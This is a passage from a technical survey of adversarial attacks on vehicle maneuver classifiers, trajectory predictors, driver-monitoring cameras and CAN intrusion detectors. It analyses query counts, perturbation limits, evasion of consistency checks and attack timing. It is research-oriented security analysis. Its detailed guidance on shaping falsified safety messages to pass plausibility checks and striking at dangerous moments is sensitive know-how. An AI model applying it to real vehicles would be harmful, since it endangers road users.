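If the recorded speeds and accelerations are consistent with each other, a template of this kind keeps them consistent in the altered signals. The change in speed from one step to the next must equal the acceleration multiplied by the time between steps. Because this rule is linear, adding, subtracting or scaling windows that obey it produces another window that obeys it. The same is not true of the on-off brake status or of the relationship between steering angle, speed and yaw rate, which is not linear.

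Offline preparation relies on different windows having similar weak points. Shen and colleagues argue that perturbations for different inputs are likely to be correlated because they all exploit the same network. They also describe earlier work on image recognition by Brunner and colleagues, who needed fewer queries because they steered the search toward smooth patterns, selected regions of the image and gradients from a substitute network.

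Similarity between windows can also make a test too easy. Two 50-step windows that start five steps apart share 45 steps, so an attacker whose templates come from one has already seen most of the other. A fair test would take templates and targets from different trips, and preferably from different drivers and roads, because a real attacker would have to use patterns from old drives on a new one.

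### What the short online search can adjust

A template based on averages will fit some drives badly, because one driver slows early for a turn, another brakes late, and a third takes the corner at 12 m/s. The online search adapts the perturbation to each drive's signals.

It could do this one value at a time, as ZOO does, but that would soon undo the agreement between speed and acceleration.

The attacker can also keep the shape of the template and adjust only its strength, perhaps with one multiplier shared by speed and acceleration and another for steering. Estimating both slopes takes four queries, compared with 400 for a window of 200 separate values. But if the classifier is most vulnerable to a brief change in steering near the end of the window, the attacker may never find it by adjusting only two multipliers. As a compromise, the attacker could divide the window into, say, five periods,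 each with its own pair of multipliers, and smooth the transitions between them. Estimating the slopes for all ten multipliers would then take 20 queries.

This reasoning is consistent with Sarker's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven Misbehavior Generation and Detection for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, which reports that the offline stage lowers the number of queries and the online stage raises the success rate. The perturbations prepared offline therefore did not work well enough on their own.

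### How traffic context restricts the perturbation

To go unnoticed, a perturbation has to be consistent with the other information available to the receiver. For example, Sarker also designed a detector of false messages that uses acceleration patterns, current traffic flow and the way vehicles move during particular maneuvers. An attack meant to be unnoticeable in context would have to pass all three kinds of checks, whether or not the attacker's method uses the same features.

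Reported acceleration limits how quickly a perturbation to speed can change more than how large it can become. Suppose a receiver accepts a mismatch of up to 0.3 m/s² between the reported acceleration and the change in reported speed. An isolated change to one speed reading can be no larger than 0.03 m/s, because the readings are a tenth of a second apart. But an attacker who adds another 0.03 m/s at every step will have raised the reported speed by 0.6 m/s after two seconds without exceeding the tolerance. By then, the reported speeds imply that the car has traveled about 0.6 meters farther than its reported positions show. Satellite positioning is often less accurate than that, so the receiver might well attribute the difference to measurement error. A longer attack would be harder to attribute to error because the gap keeps growing.

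Traffic flow affects the size. A simple rule would be

|δ| ≤ *k* · σ

where σ is the spread of speeds among nearby vehicles and *k* is a constant that the attacker chooses. With *k* at 0.5, an attacker could alter the speed by 1 m/s in stop-and-go traffic with a spread of 2 m/s, but only by 0.15 m/s on an open highway with a spread of 0.3 m/s. The same method could therefore succeed often in one kind of traffic and rarely in the other. A single success rate depends on how much of each the recordings contain. It also depends on whether the attacker must attack every window or can wait for a favorable one.

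The maneuver restricts which signals can change together. In the template example, the attacker lowers a turning car's steering angle from 90 to 72 degrees, but the car's heading still changes at the original rate, and a BSM includes both heading and yaw rate. If the classifier doesn't read these two entries, the attacker can alter them to match the false steering angle without using any queries, since they don't affect the output. Radar and cameras are harder to deceive, because a following car can use them to detect the turn directly.

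These limits shorten the search by ruling out most possible perturbations before the first query, but they can also make it fail. For example, if every change that would switch the classification from "left turn" to "lane keeping" requires an implausible jump in speed, no permitted perturbation exists and more queries won't help. A context-aware attack can therefore use fewer queries than an unrestricted one and still have a lower success rate, so comparing the two is only informative if both have to pass the same plausibility checks.

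### A 71.49% success rate with 27 queries

Sarker reports an average success rate of 71.49% for the dissertation's black-box attack, with 27.31 queries and a perturbation of 4.35%. These figures describe the attack as a whole and may not match the results in any one of the group's papers. In the seminar, the group reported much shorter generation times and smaller perturbations than existing attacks on two real driving datasets, but the C2M2 abstract gives no numbers.

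The query count is the most striking of the three figures. Each slope takes two queries to estimate, so an attack that tested values one by one, without preparation, could test only 13 values in 27 queries, less than 7% of a 200-value window. The low count must therefore be due mostly to the preparation, to changing many values at once, or to both.

Needing only 27 queries also brings the attack closer to real time if the attacker has a copy of the classifier to query. If the copy takes two milliseconds to process a window, 27 queries take 54 milliseconds, which fits into the tenth of a second between two messages, while the 400 queries for a full ZOO gradient take 0.8 seconds. Without a copy, the saving makes little practical difference, because sending 27 fresh five-second windows by radio would still take more than two minutes, and most maneuvers last a few seconds.

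The attack's efficiency depends heavily on how the average of 27.31 queries treats failed attempts. The attack fails in 28.51% of attempts, or about 0.4 times for each success. If the average covers only successful attempts, and a failed attempt runs to a limit of 2,000 queries as in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, the attack actually needs around 825 queries per success. If the average covers all attempts and failures run to the limit, the limit cannot have been higher than about 95, because the failures alone would otherwise raise the average above 27.31. The number of queries would be impressively low in the second case and fairly ordinary in the first.

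Any queries made during preparation would add to the total. If the offline stage only analyzes recorded driving, as the seminar abstract suggests, it needs no queries. If it also tests candidate perturbations on the target classifier, the number of added queries per attack depends on how often the attacker reuses the results. For example, 10,000 preparatory queries add ten per attack if the attacker uses the results in 1,000 attacks, but 1,000 per attack if the attacker uses them in only ten.

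The 4.35% is harder to interpret because a percentage can refer to either common distance, L2 or L0. Shen and colleagues list both percentages among their measures. For example, a window with 50 speed readings, all of 15 m/s, has an overall magnitude of about 106, calculated in the same way as an L2 distance. A perturbation of 4.35% by L2 could raise every reading by 0.65 m/s, or raise a single reading by 4.6 m/s and leave the rest unchanged. A perturbation of 4.35% by L0 would alter eight or nine values in a 200-value window, with no limit on how much each one changes.

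| Meaning of 4.35% | Example | Likely to stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| L2, spread evenly | all 50 speeds raised by 0.65 m/s | not from one message to the next, but after five seconds the speeds imply 3.3 m more travel than the positions |
| L2, concentrated | one speed raised by 4.6 m/s | yes, since it implies an acceleration of 46 m/s² |
| L0 | eight or nine of 200 values altered | depends on the size of the changes |

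A perturbation that is small in percentage terms may still be noticeable. A better measure would be the share of altered windows that pass a stated set of consistency checks, compared with the share of unaltered windows that do.

An average success rate can also hide whether an attack works in the cases that matter most for safety. Mistaking a left turn for braking may do little harm, because the following car should slow down either way, but mistaking it for lane keeping is more dangerous. With four classes, there are twelve ways to turn one class into another. A targeted attack could fail every time on three of them and still average 71.5% if it succeeded about 95% of the time on the other nine. Those three might include the most dangerous confusions or only harmless ones.

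The 71.49% figure is not directly comparable with the 76% average that Shen and colleagues reported in 2022 for their combined method, because most of the data behind that average are unrelated to driving. They also did not run the two-stage attack alongside their new methods, although Sarker, Shen and Sen worked on both projects. A test on the same windows could show whether a prepared starting point is better than a well-chosen step size, or whether the two work best together. Shen and colleagues' published procedures already accept an initial perturbation as an input, so combining the two should not be difficult.

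Another part of the dissertation is indirectly relevant to how hard these attacks are. To show how driving data can reveal where someone has been, Sarker classified a trip's brake signal into four maneuvers and matched their sequence to possible paths. The method recovered around 89% of the original routes. This suggests that braking alone carries a lot of information about the maneuver, although the path search also contributed. If an attacker changes speed and steering but not the brake signal, a second, simpler classifier may therefore still be able to recover the true maneuver.

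### Avoiding a recognizable pattern

If an attacker reuses prepared perturbations, a defender who has seen a template before can look for it again, even when each separate change is too small to notice.

Suppose an attacker raises all 50 speed readings in a window by 0.1 m/s, and the defender can predict each reading with a typical error of 0.1 m/s. No single reading looks wrong. But if the errors are independent, the typical error of the average over 50 readings is 0.1/√50, or 0.014 m/s, and the shift is seven times that. The errors are not independent in real driving, because a prediction that is too low now will probably still be too low a tenth of a second later. If the 50 readings carry only as much information as five independent ones, the shift is about 2.2 times the typical error. That is suspicious, but an alarm set to catch it would also produce false alarms. The same calculation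 works for a template of any shape, as long as the defender knows the shape.

Besides the attack with the 71.49% success rate, Sarker mentions one "that can avoid being predicted". This may be the suspicion-free attack that Sarker and colleagues presented in July 2021, since an attack that follows a predictable pattern would soon arouse suspicion. An attacker could be less predictable by choosing at random among several templates, or by varying the timing and strength of each. With either method, the attacker will sometimes use a template that is not the best one for the situation, and the online search then has more to correct. Random choice helps only a little against a defender who has collected all the templates, because testing for ten known shapes takes hardly longer than testing for one.

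### When the window starts late

In a standard experiment on recorded signals, the experimenter cuts a recording into windows, alters one and gives it to the classifier, so the perturbation and the window always start together. On the road, the receiving car sets when each window starts, and the sender has no obvious way to find out when that is.

Suppose an attacker prepares a perturbation for a 50-step window, but the classifier's window starts 12 steps later than planned. At ten messages a second, that is a delay of 1.2 seconds. The classifier now receives this:

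| Position in the classifier's window | Perturbation planned for it | Perturbation that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1–38 | steps 1–38 | steps 13–50 |
| 39–50 | steps 39–50 | none |

The first 12 steps of the perturbation are wasted. The other 38 land 12 positions too early in the window, so the last 12 positions contain unaltered signals. This especially weakens an attack that concentrates its changes near the end of the window, where an LSTM has had the least time to forget them.

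Network design affects how much the delay matters. A convolutional filter responds to the same shape wherever it occurs, so a shift may have little effect on a network that averages its filters' outputs over the whole window. It will have more effect on a network that gives each position its own weights. But the driving signals have also moved on by 12 steps, so a change that worked against the start of a turn now falls on the middle of it.

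If the classifier reads consecutive 50-step windows without overlap, and the attacker doesn't know when they start, the perturbation has only a 1 in 50 chance of lining up exactly with a window. On average, only about the first 25 steps of the perturbation fall in the window where it starts, and the rest fall in the next one.

Many classifiers would instead slide the window forward by one step with each new message. The perturbation is then certain to line up with a window as planned, but only for a tenth of a second. A 50-step perturbation appears at least partly in 99 successive windows and lines up with only one. If the car waits for several identical outputs before it reacts, one wrong label will have no effect. A success rate measured on perfectly aligned windows is therefore weak evidence of how long the wrong label would last.

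The group's 2023 paper proposed attacks that take misalignment into account. The options described here are inferred from the arithmetic, not taken from that paper. One is to look for a perturbation that works reasonably well at many alignments, by minimizing the average penalty over a set of possible delays. Testing five delays at each step would multiply the number of queries by five, from 27 to about 137. The perturbation is also likely to be larger than one made for a single alignment, because it has to work at several.

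An attacker could also repeat a short pattern for as long as the attack lasts. If the pattern repeats every ten steps, a delay of 12 steps has the same effect on the perturbation as a delay of two, so the attacker has only ten alignments to consider and leaves no unaltered stretch at the end. A constant shift is the extreme case and is identical at every alignment, but it is one of the weakest perturbations. A defender could also look for the regular repetition. A third option is to infer the start of the window from the victim's reactions, but a car's visible behavior doesn't reliably indicate its classifier's outputs.

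Even with perfect alignment, the search needs the whole window to calculate the output, and by the time the last signal exists, the sender has already broadcast the first 49, which the attacker can no longer alter. A malicious driver who plans a turn in advance could predict the signals and compute the perturbation beforehand, but any prediction error would weaken the attack. Alternatively, the attacker could alter only the messages not yet sent. With one second left in a five-second window, those cover ten of the 50 steps. Offline perturbations have a clear advantage because the attacker can begin sending one before the signals are complete, but the queries of the online stage still have to run on predicted signals.

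### What happens after the wrong label

A recording continues in the same way whatever the classifier outputs, so researchers can repeat experiments and compare attacks on identical signals. For the same reason, a successful attack means only that the classifier output a wrong label, and the same wrong label can be harmless or dangerous depending on how long it lasts.

Suppose the leading car brakes at 3 m/s² and the following car, having classified the maneuver as lane keeping, holds its speed. The distance between them shrinks by ½ · 3 · *t*², where *t* is the duration of the mistake in seconds:

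| Duration of the wrong label | Distance lost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 cm |
| 1 s | 1.5 m |
| 3 s | 13.5 m |

If the experimenter scores a single window of a recording, each of these could count as one successful attack. The calculation also assumes that the car acts on the label. A following car with radar would measure the closing distance directly and might brake before the classifier output the correct label. A human driver who saw the brake lights might do the same.

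The effect on surrounding traffic is even harder to measure from recorded signals. A false "braking" label would cause congestion only if the victim slowed down, the cars behind reacted, and their reactions grew along the line instead of dying out. That depends on the distances between the cars and how each one responds. The recorded cars behind the victim had no reason to slow down, so their speeds stay as recorded.

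## Experiments by other groups on related models

Most published attacks on maneuver classifiers come from the University of Virginia group. Other researchers have attacked general time-series classifiers, trajectory predictors, intrusion detectors, and driver-activity classifiers, which label what someone is doing at the wheel.

### Time-series classifiers

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) reports an early result on vehicle data. One of its datasets, FordA, consists of cases with 500 measurements of engine noise each, from which a classifier decides whether part of the car shows a certain symptom. Two white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), reduced the classifier's accuracy by 57.9% and 70.2% respectively. In these tests, FGSM calculated the gradient once and moved every value by 0.1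 in the direction that increases the classifier's error. BIM took many smaller steps and recalculated the gradient after each, but kept every value within 0.1 of the original. Whether the percentages are points or shares of the original accuracy, both attacks left the classifier below 43%, worse than guessing between two classes.

The same attacks reduced accuracy by 43.2% and 56.9% on average over 85 datasets. Short series were harder to attack. Series of only 24 values, on electricity demand in Italy, were the second hardest, probably because an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 can make a total change of 2.4 over 24 values, compared with 50 over 500. For a 200-value driving window, the total would be 20.

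Both attacks need the network's weights. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the attacker see only the class probabilities and required the attack to produce a specific wrong class. Their method, BlackTreeS, first searches for the positions that most affect the output. It divides the series into large stretches, shifts all the values in each stretch together, and measures how far the output moves toward the target class. It keeps the most influential stretches and divides them again until it reaches single positions. It then estimates a separate slope for each of these positions, much as ZOO does, and changes only those values. If the attack hasn't succeeded, it adds more positions, up to a maximum of 100.

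On UWave, a gesture-recognition benchmark with three signals, 315 time steps and eight classes, BlackTreeS succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on average when it searched for positions, compared with 27.5% when Ding and colleagues chose the same number of positions at random. This difference supports the idea behind ZOO-MWU, the Virginia group's method for directing queries to the most useful positions.

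The averages hide large differences between networks:

| Network | BlackTreeS success | AutoZOOM success | White-box success (PGD) | BlackTreeS inputs detected | AutoZOOM inputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 27.3% | 19.3% | 21.6% | 6.8% | 90.9% |
| Two-directional recurrent | 26.1% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 58.0% | 5.7% | 100% |
| Temporal convolutional | 60.2% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 21.6% | 80.7% |
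| Self-attention | 73.9% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 28.4% | 96.6% |

UWave's test set has 88 series, so BlackTreeS's improvement over AutoZOOM on the LSTM amounts to seven more successful attacks. Its larger gain is in avoiding detection. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a series, and it flagged any series it rebuilt badly. If detection doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds, about 25% of BlackTreeS attempts on the LSTM both succeeded and went undetected, compared with less than 2% for AutoZOOM.

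Ding and colleagues say attacks are easy to detect because realistic time series make up a tiny part of all possible series, so an arbitrary change soon produces one that looks wrong. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) likewise describes stealthy attacks as much harder to craft on time series than on images.

### Are recurrent networks harder to mislead?

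The low success rates on recurrent networks matter here because many maneuver classifiers contain an LSTM. Ding and colleagues argue that such networks multiply values together and pass them through nonlinear functions, so their slopes can be steep and change quickly, and an attacker who changes many values at once estimates them poorly. They illustrate this with the function *x*₁ · *x*₂. At the point (3, 1), the true slopes are 1 and 3, but raising both values together gives only their sum, 4. The same would happen with the linear function *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, so this shows why joint estimates are rough but not why recurrent networks are especially hard to attack.

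The white-box results also cast doubt on the explanation, because they suggest that the low success rates may be due partly to weak attacks. PGD, an iterative attack similar to BIM, used the LSTM's exact gradient and still succeeded less often than BlackTreeS. In principle, an attacker with more information can always do at least as well, so PGD must have fallen short of what was possible.

Results from Baronov and colleagues, who train a second network to generate perturbations, support the same conclusion. Against an LSTM, an iterative gradient attack changed the predicted class in 82% and 87% of cases on two datasets, but in only 11% on a third dataset, which concerns household electricity use. The iterated version of their generator changed 67% of predictions on the third dataset. An experimenter who had tried only the gradient attack on that dataset might have concluded that the LSTM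 was robust.

Their attacks could change each value by 0.3 to 0.4 in normalized data, which is a lot for a driving signal. If one unit is one standard deviation, and that is 3 m/s for speed, a change of 0.3 is 0.9 m/s. At ten readings a second, raising one speed reading by that amount and lowering the next by the same amount would add an apparent deceleration of 18 m/s². Success under such a limit is therefore weak evidence that an attack could pass a physical check.

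A 2026 comparison in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* gives BlackTreeS some independent support. BlackTreeS succeeded in 74.0% of attempts on one dataset and 51.8% on another, compared with about 85% and 50% for the white-box attack mentioned earlier. Access to the probabilities was therefore clearly less useful than access to the weights on the first dataset, but almost as useful on the second, where the difference is within the margin of error.

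### Trajectory predictors and the vehicle's past path

Researchers measure a trajectory predictor's error in two ways. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and real paths, and the final displacement error is the distance between their endpoints.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang and colleagues increased prediction errors by altering the vehicle's past path. According to the summary by Zheng, Ying and colleagues in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, the attack makes small, physically possible changes to a normal path and can push the prediction sideways or lengthwise to create a dangerous situation. It caused significant errors in three predictors.

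An invented example shows how a small change in position can mislead a predictor. Suppose the predictor receives a car's position every half second, and the latest position is 0.2 m farther left than it would be on a straight course. The car now appears to be drifting left at 0.4 m/s. A predictor that continued this drift for six seconds would place the car 2.4 m to the left, probably in the next lane. Real predictors are less crude, but they also have to distinguish a slight drift within the lane from the start of a lane change.

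Physical rules limit such changes mainly through acceleration. Moving one position in the middle of a path by a distance *d* changes the implied acceleration at that point by 2*d*/*t*², where *t* is the time between positions. If positions are half a second apart, a shift of 0.2 m changes the acceleration by 1.6 m/s², which is normal for a car. If they are a tenth of a second apart, as in a stream of BSMs, the same shift changes it by 40 m/s², which no ordinary car could achieve. An attacker who alters BSMs would therefore have to build up the shift gradually, as with a false speed.

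A brief weave within the lane is physically easy for an attacker, but it would stand out among cars moving steadily along an open highway. An attacker who actually drives the altered path doesn't have to falsify any data, because the car's position, speed and heading match what radar and cameras measure. Zheng and colleagues point out that driving this way may endanger the attacker. Sending false basic safety messages (BSMs) avoids that danger, but the messages have to pass the receiver's consistency checks.

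### Attacks through the map

Zheng and colleagues altered the map that the predictor uses and left the vehicle's path unchanged. They assume that the attacker can modify maps on the server that the victim's car downloads them from. Some predictors store the map as an image with separate layers for features such as lanes and crosswalks, while others store it as a set of points along the lanes. In the black-box attack, the attacker could change up to 50 pixels in a 100-by-100 image, or move each lane point by up to 1 unit in each coordinate.

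They used particle swarm optimization to find a harmful change without gradients. The method starts with many candidate changes, runs the predictor on each, and moves the candidates toward the best ones found so far. An attack on an image map uses 50 candidates and 30 rounds, or about 1,500 queries. For maps made of points, the settings are 100 candidates and 100 rounds, which implies about 10,000 queries.

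They tested four predictors on recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each predictor received two seconds of history and predicted the next six seconds. The errors, in meters, were:

| Predictor | Map type | Average error before | Average error after black-box attack | Final error before | Final error after black-box attack | Final error after white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
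| Trajectron++ | image | 2.37 | 2.71 | 5.36 | 6.67 | 11.11 |
| AgentFormer | image | 1.45 | 1.70 | 2.86 | 3.73 | 6.10 |
| PGP | points | 0.94 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| LaPred | points | 1.22 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.91 |

According to the abstract, the attacks increase prediction errors by 29–110%, but this range mixes white-box and black-box results. The black-box attack alone raised the average error by 14–34% and the final error by 24–88%. For the image maps, the white-box figures in the table also come from slightly adjusting many pixels. Under the black-box attack's 50-pixel limit, the white-box attack produced final errors of 8.51 m for Trajectron++ and 5.26 m for AgentFormer.

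The direction of a prediction error matters more than its size. In two white-box examples, Trajectron++ predicted a turn in the wrong direction for a car that was turning left, and PGP predicted a lane shift for a car that stayed in its lane. An attacker would want the same kinds of mistake from a maneuver classifier. A larger error is not necessarily dangerous. PGP was still more accurate on average after the black-box attack than AgentFormer was before it. The scoring also counts only the best of each predictor's ten candidate paths, while a real car wouldn't know which one was best.

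This test used recorded traffic, so the errors had no effect on it, as in other tests on recordings. In simulated attacks on lane-change policies, errors can affect the traffic because these policies choose the car's own maneuvers.

### Driver-activity classifiers

Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024), in *BB-PATCH*, attacked classifiers that decide from a photograph whether a driver is driving safely or doing something distracting, such as using a phone. The attacker is the driver, who sticks a printed pattern on the camera to make the system output "safe driving".

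To design the pattern without gradients, Kumar and colleagues changed it at random and compared the classifier's error before and after. They averaged over different positions, sizes and rotations, so that the pattern would not have to sit in one exact place. Their test images came from a public dataset of 44 drivers, photographed from the passenger's side. They compared their patch with an earlier white-box design:

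| Network | Accuracy without a patch | With the black-box patch | With the white-box patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.6% | 51.2% | 65.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.1% | 75.3% | 60.5% |
| MobileNet | 96.8% | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| ConvNet | 97.3% | 82.1% | 89.5% |
| Xception | 96.0% | 55.3% | 56.7% |

The black-box patch did more damage than the white-box one on four of the five networks. As with PGD, the white-box attack probably wasn't as strong as it could have been.

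Accuracy is also an awkward measure of this attack. If half the images show safe driving, a patch that made the network label every image "safe" would reduce accuracy to 50%, and so would one that made it label images at random. But the first patch would suppress every warning to a distracted driver, and the second only half of them. The share of distracted drivers whom the network labels as safe would measure the threat directly.

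A visible sticker also doesn't have to look natural to the classifier, whereas altered speed and steering values must look natural if the receiver checks its inputs.

### Intrusion detectors on the car's internal network

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, compared three levels of access on the same detectors. Their attacker already controls a device on the car's CAN bus and sends malicious messages, such as false sensor readings, which it tries to adjust until the detector accepts them.

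The experiments covered six neural networks used as detectors. Some predict the next message from the previous ones, while others compress and rebuild the messages. A large gap between the network's output and the real message raises an alarm. The white-box attacker has access to the detector itself. The grey-box attacker has only the detector's training data and uses it to build a substitute. The black-box attacker never queries the detector and builds a substitute from separate recordings, which could in principle come from a similar car.

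The main measure was recall, the share of malicious messages that the detector catches. These are the average losses, in percentage points, for two versions of BIM and for DeepFool, which treats the detector's boundary as a straight line and moves the message just past it:

| Access | BIM with shrinking steps | BIM with an L2 step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 7.8 | 20.1 | 30.9 |
| Grey-box | 0.8 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
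| Black-box | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

An attacker with the detector's own training data did almost no better than one with separate recordings. Using the same network design for the substitute didn't noticeably help either when the training data differed. Longari and colleagues may have made the black-box attack easier than it would be in practice, because they obtained the separate recordings by splitting each dataset in two. Recordings from another car of the same model would probably differ more from the detector's training data.

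In one grey-box test, perturbations generated with a substitute model that processed only one message at a time raised the detection rate of other networks by up to 16 points. An attacker who cannot query the detector would not know this had happened.

#### Did the altered traffic still do harm?

Longari and colleagues plotted the signals to see whether the altered messages kept their malicious effect, and some did. In other cases, the algorithm had changed the false signal until it nearly matched what the genuine device would have sent, so the message passed the detector but no longer did anything harmful. In still other cases, the algorithm could not get some or all of the messages past the detector.

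They did not count how often each outcome occurred, so the loss of recall is an upper limit on the loss of protection. For example, if a detector's recall falls by ten points but half the newly missed messages have become harmless, only five of those points are missed attacks.

A successful perturbation of a maneuver classifier's input changes the label by definition, so it can be harmless only if the car doesn't act on that label.

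#### Could the attack run in time?

The algorithms try up to 50 successive changes to a message, which is too slow for the CAN bus. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could prepare a complete sequence in advance and send it later. They took sequences that had fully escaped detection, then searched the recordings for other moments when at least the ten preceding messages matched those before the original sequence.

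The prepared attack worked well for two of the twelve message types, whose signals changed slowly and stayed near a few common values. One sequence had nearly 1,800 possible insertion points, and sequences preceded by long matching stretches (38 messages on average) escaped detection 95% of the time. The other ten types offered few opportunities. Their successful cases needed more than 37 matching messages on average, so the attack worked reliably only when traffic repeated almost the whole 40-message window that the detectors read.

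Two drivers approaching the same turn are very unlikely to produce identical speeds and steering angles for 3.8 seconds, the time covered by 38 BSMs at ten a second. This helps explain why the Virginia group's attack adjusts its prepared perturbations during the drive.

### Which findings carry over to maneuver classifiers

| Model attacked | Input | Attacker's access | Limit on the change | Result |
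|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine-noise classifier | 500 noise measurements | weights | 0.1 per value | accuracy down 57.9% and 70.2% |
| Gesture classifiers | three signals, 315 steps | class probabilities | 0.3 per value, at most 100 positions | targeted success of 26–27% on recurrent networks and 100% on a convolutional one |
| Trajectory predictors, altered path | past positions | white-box and black-box | physical rules of motion | significant errors in three predictors |
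| Trajectory predictors, altered map | map and past positions | predicted paths | 50 pixels, or 1 unit per coordinate | final error up 24–88% |
| Driver-activity classifiers | photographs of the driver | model outputs | patch area only | accuracy down from 96–98% to 51–82% |
| Intrusion detectors | CAN messages | substitute trained on separate recordings | values that a real message can carry | recall down 10.4 points on average with DeepFool |

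Maneuver classifiers very likely share the basic weakness. Separate groups found it in convolutional, recurrent and self-attention networks, on many kinds of data, and it would be surprising if ordinary training protected a maneuver classifier from it.

The success rates are much less transferable. The success rate of Baronov and colleagues' gradient attack on the same type of network ranged from 11% to 87%, depending on the dataset. A rate measured on gestures or engine noise is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack could get a left turn classified as lane keeping.

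Attacks built on substitute models have had mixed success against other models, and differences between the experiments help explain why. In the 2019 study, perturbations built on one convolutional network reduced the accuracy of another by 38.2% and 42.8%, not far below the averages for the original network. But both networks had the same training data, and any wrong class counted as success. DeepFool lost about two thirds of its effect when Longari and colleagues transferred it to an unfamiliar detector. Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced a chosen class, and their attacks using a substitute succeeded in only 10.9% of attempts on average. An attacker who wants a manufacturer's private classifier to output a particular wrong maneuver faces conditions closer to those in the last two experiments, so success rates on a substitute probably overstate how often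 the attack would work on the car's classifier.

Longari and colleagues require every altered value to fit into a real message. This rule would be easy to adopt for driving signals, and would rule out fractional brake values. In the past-path attack, the reported motion must also be one that a car could really make. A test of a maneuver classifier could apply both rules.

The map and camera results carry over least, because a maneuver classifier that reads only BSM signals uses neither input.

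## Simulations of what a wrong output does to the vehicle

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a simulated vehicle, and the vehicle's new position affects what happens next. Researchers can then count collisions instead of wrong labels. The two counts can differ widely because several other parts of the car process a label before it affects the brakes or the steering.

### From a wrong label to a collision

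Suppose a car in the right lane is traveling at 25 m/s. Another car, 20 m ahead in the left lane and moving at 20 m/s, starts to change into the right lane. Its altered BSMs make the rear car's classifier output "lane keeping" instead of "right lane change".

| Stage in the following car | With the correct label | With the wrong label | What could absorb the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | the other car will enter this lane | the other car will stay in its lane | measured positions that show it drifting sideways |
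| Planning | slow to 20 m/s | hold 25 m/s | a plan that leaves room for both possibilities |
| Control | brake gently | keep the speed steady | cruise control that keeps its own distance by radar |
| Safeguards | no action needed | the other car appears close ahead | emergency braking or an alert driver |

The gap shrinks by 5 m every second until the following car brakes. Slowing to 20 m/s at a gentle 3 m/s² closes the gap by another 4.2 m. With the correct label from the start, the gap ends at 15.8 m. If the wrong label delays braking by two seconds, it ends at 5.8 m, which is uncomfortably close but not a crash. The cars collide only if the delay exceeds about 3.2 seconds, or 3.7 seconds if the following car then brakes hard at 8 m/s². With a starting gap of 40 m, the delay would have to exceed seven seconds, and by then the other car would clearly be in the lane.

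Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced chains like this one through 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that fooling one component does not guarantee harm from the whole system. Persistence matters a great deal in their analysis, which classes an attack as intermittent if it works on fewer than 90% of camera or sensor frames. An intermittent attack can mislead the object tracker but cannot directly mislead trajectory prediction. However, the tracker may smooth over the gaps and make the error continuous. Their survey leaves out attacks through vehicle-to-vehicle messages, but the same reasoning suggests that a maneuver label that keeps reverting to the correct class would do little harm unless a later component retained the wrong label.

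Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much of a neural network's error the rest of a car's software can absorb. They attacked three complete driving programs, called agents, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The attacker placed a printed pattern in the scene, knowing the weights of each agent's neural network but unable to change the rest of its software. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents.

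Patterns designed to steer the car off course also misled the networks, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, compare the network's planned path with the next point on a GPS route, and steer toward the GPS point if the two differ too much. Even when Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, these cars stayed in their lanes. The attack pushed TCP out of its lane only after they switched off its GPS rule. The pattern failed against NEAT even with the rule off, probably because of the controller that converts its planned path into steering commands. For TCP, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

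Radar could help protect against wrong maneuver labels as GPS did for these agents, though it would probably help more against some labels than others. A false "lane keeping" label implies that the lane ahead will stay clear, and radar can show that this is wrong as soon as the other car moves over. A false "braking" label is harder to dismiss, because a car that waited for radar to confirm every warning would lose the benefit of early warnings. Similarly, the rules that Wong and colleagues describe correct the direction of travel but do not protect against stopping attacks, which cause unnecessary stops.

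Safeguards can also fail when their inputs are false. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Many of the unsafe outcomes came from controllers that worked as designed but relied on assumptions that false objects violated. Simple changes to the controllers reduced the failures. An emergency brake would have a similar weakness if it used the maneuver label to decide whether a threat is real, but not if it relied only on measured distance and speed.

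### Attacking at the critical moment

A two-second mistake is harmless on an empty road, so an attacker who can wait for a dangerous moment has a large advantage. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The system they attacked estimates that distance with a camera and a neural network. The attack makes the lead car seem farther away so that the victim's car speeds up. They call the attack context-aware because its timing depends on the traffic situation.

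The timing of the attack depends on headway time, which is the distance to the lead car divided by the following car's speed. Speeding up is dangerous if the headway time is below a safe limit of two or three seconds and the following car is already faster than the lead car. The attack starts only when both conditions hold.

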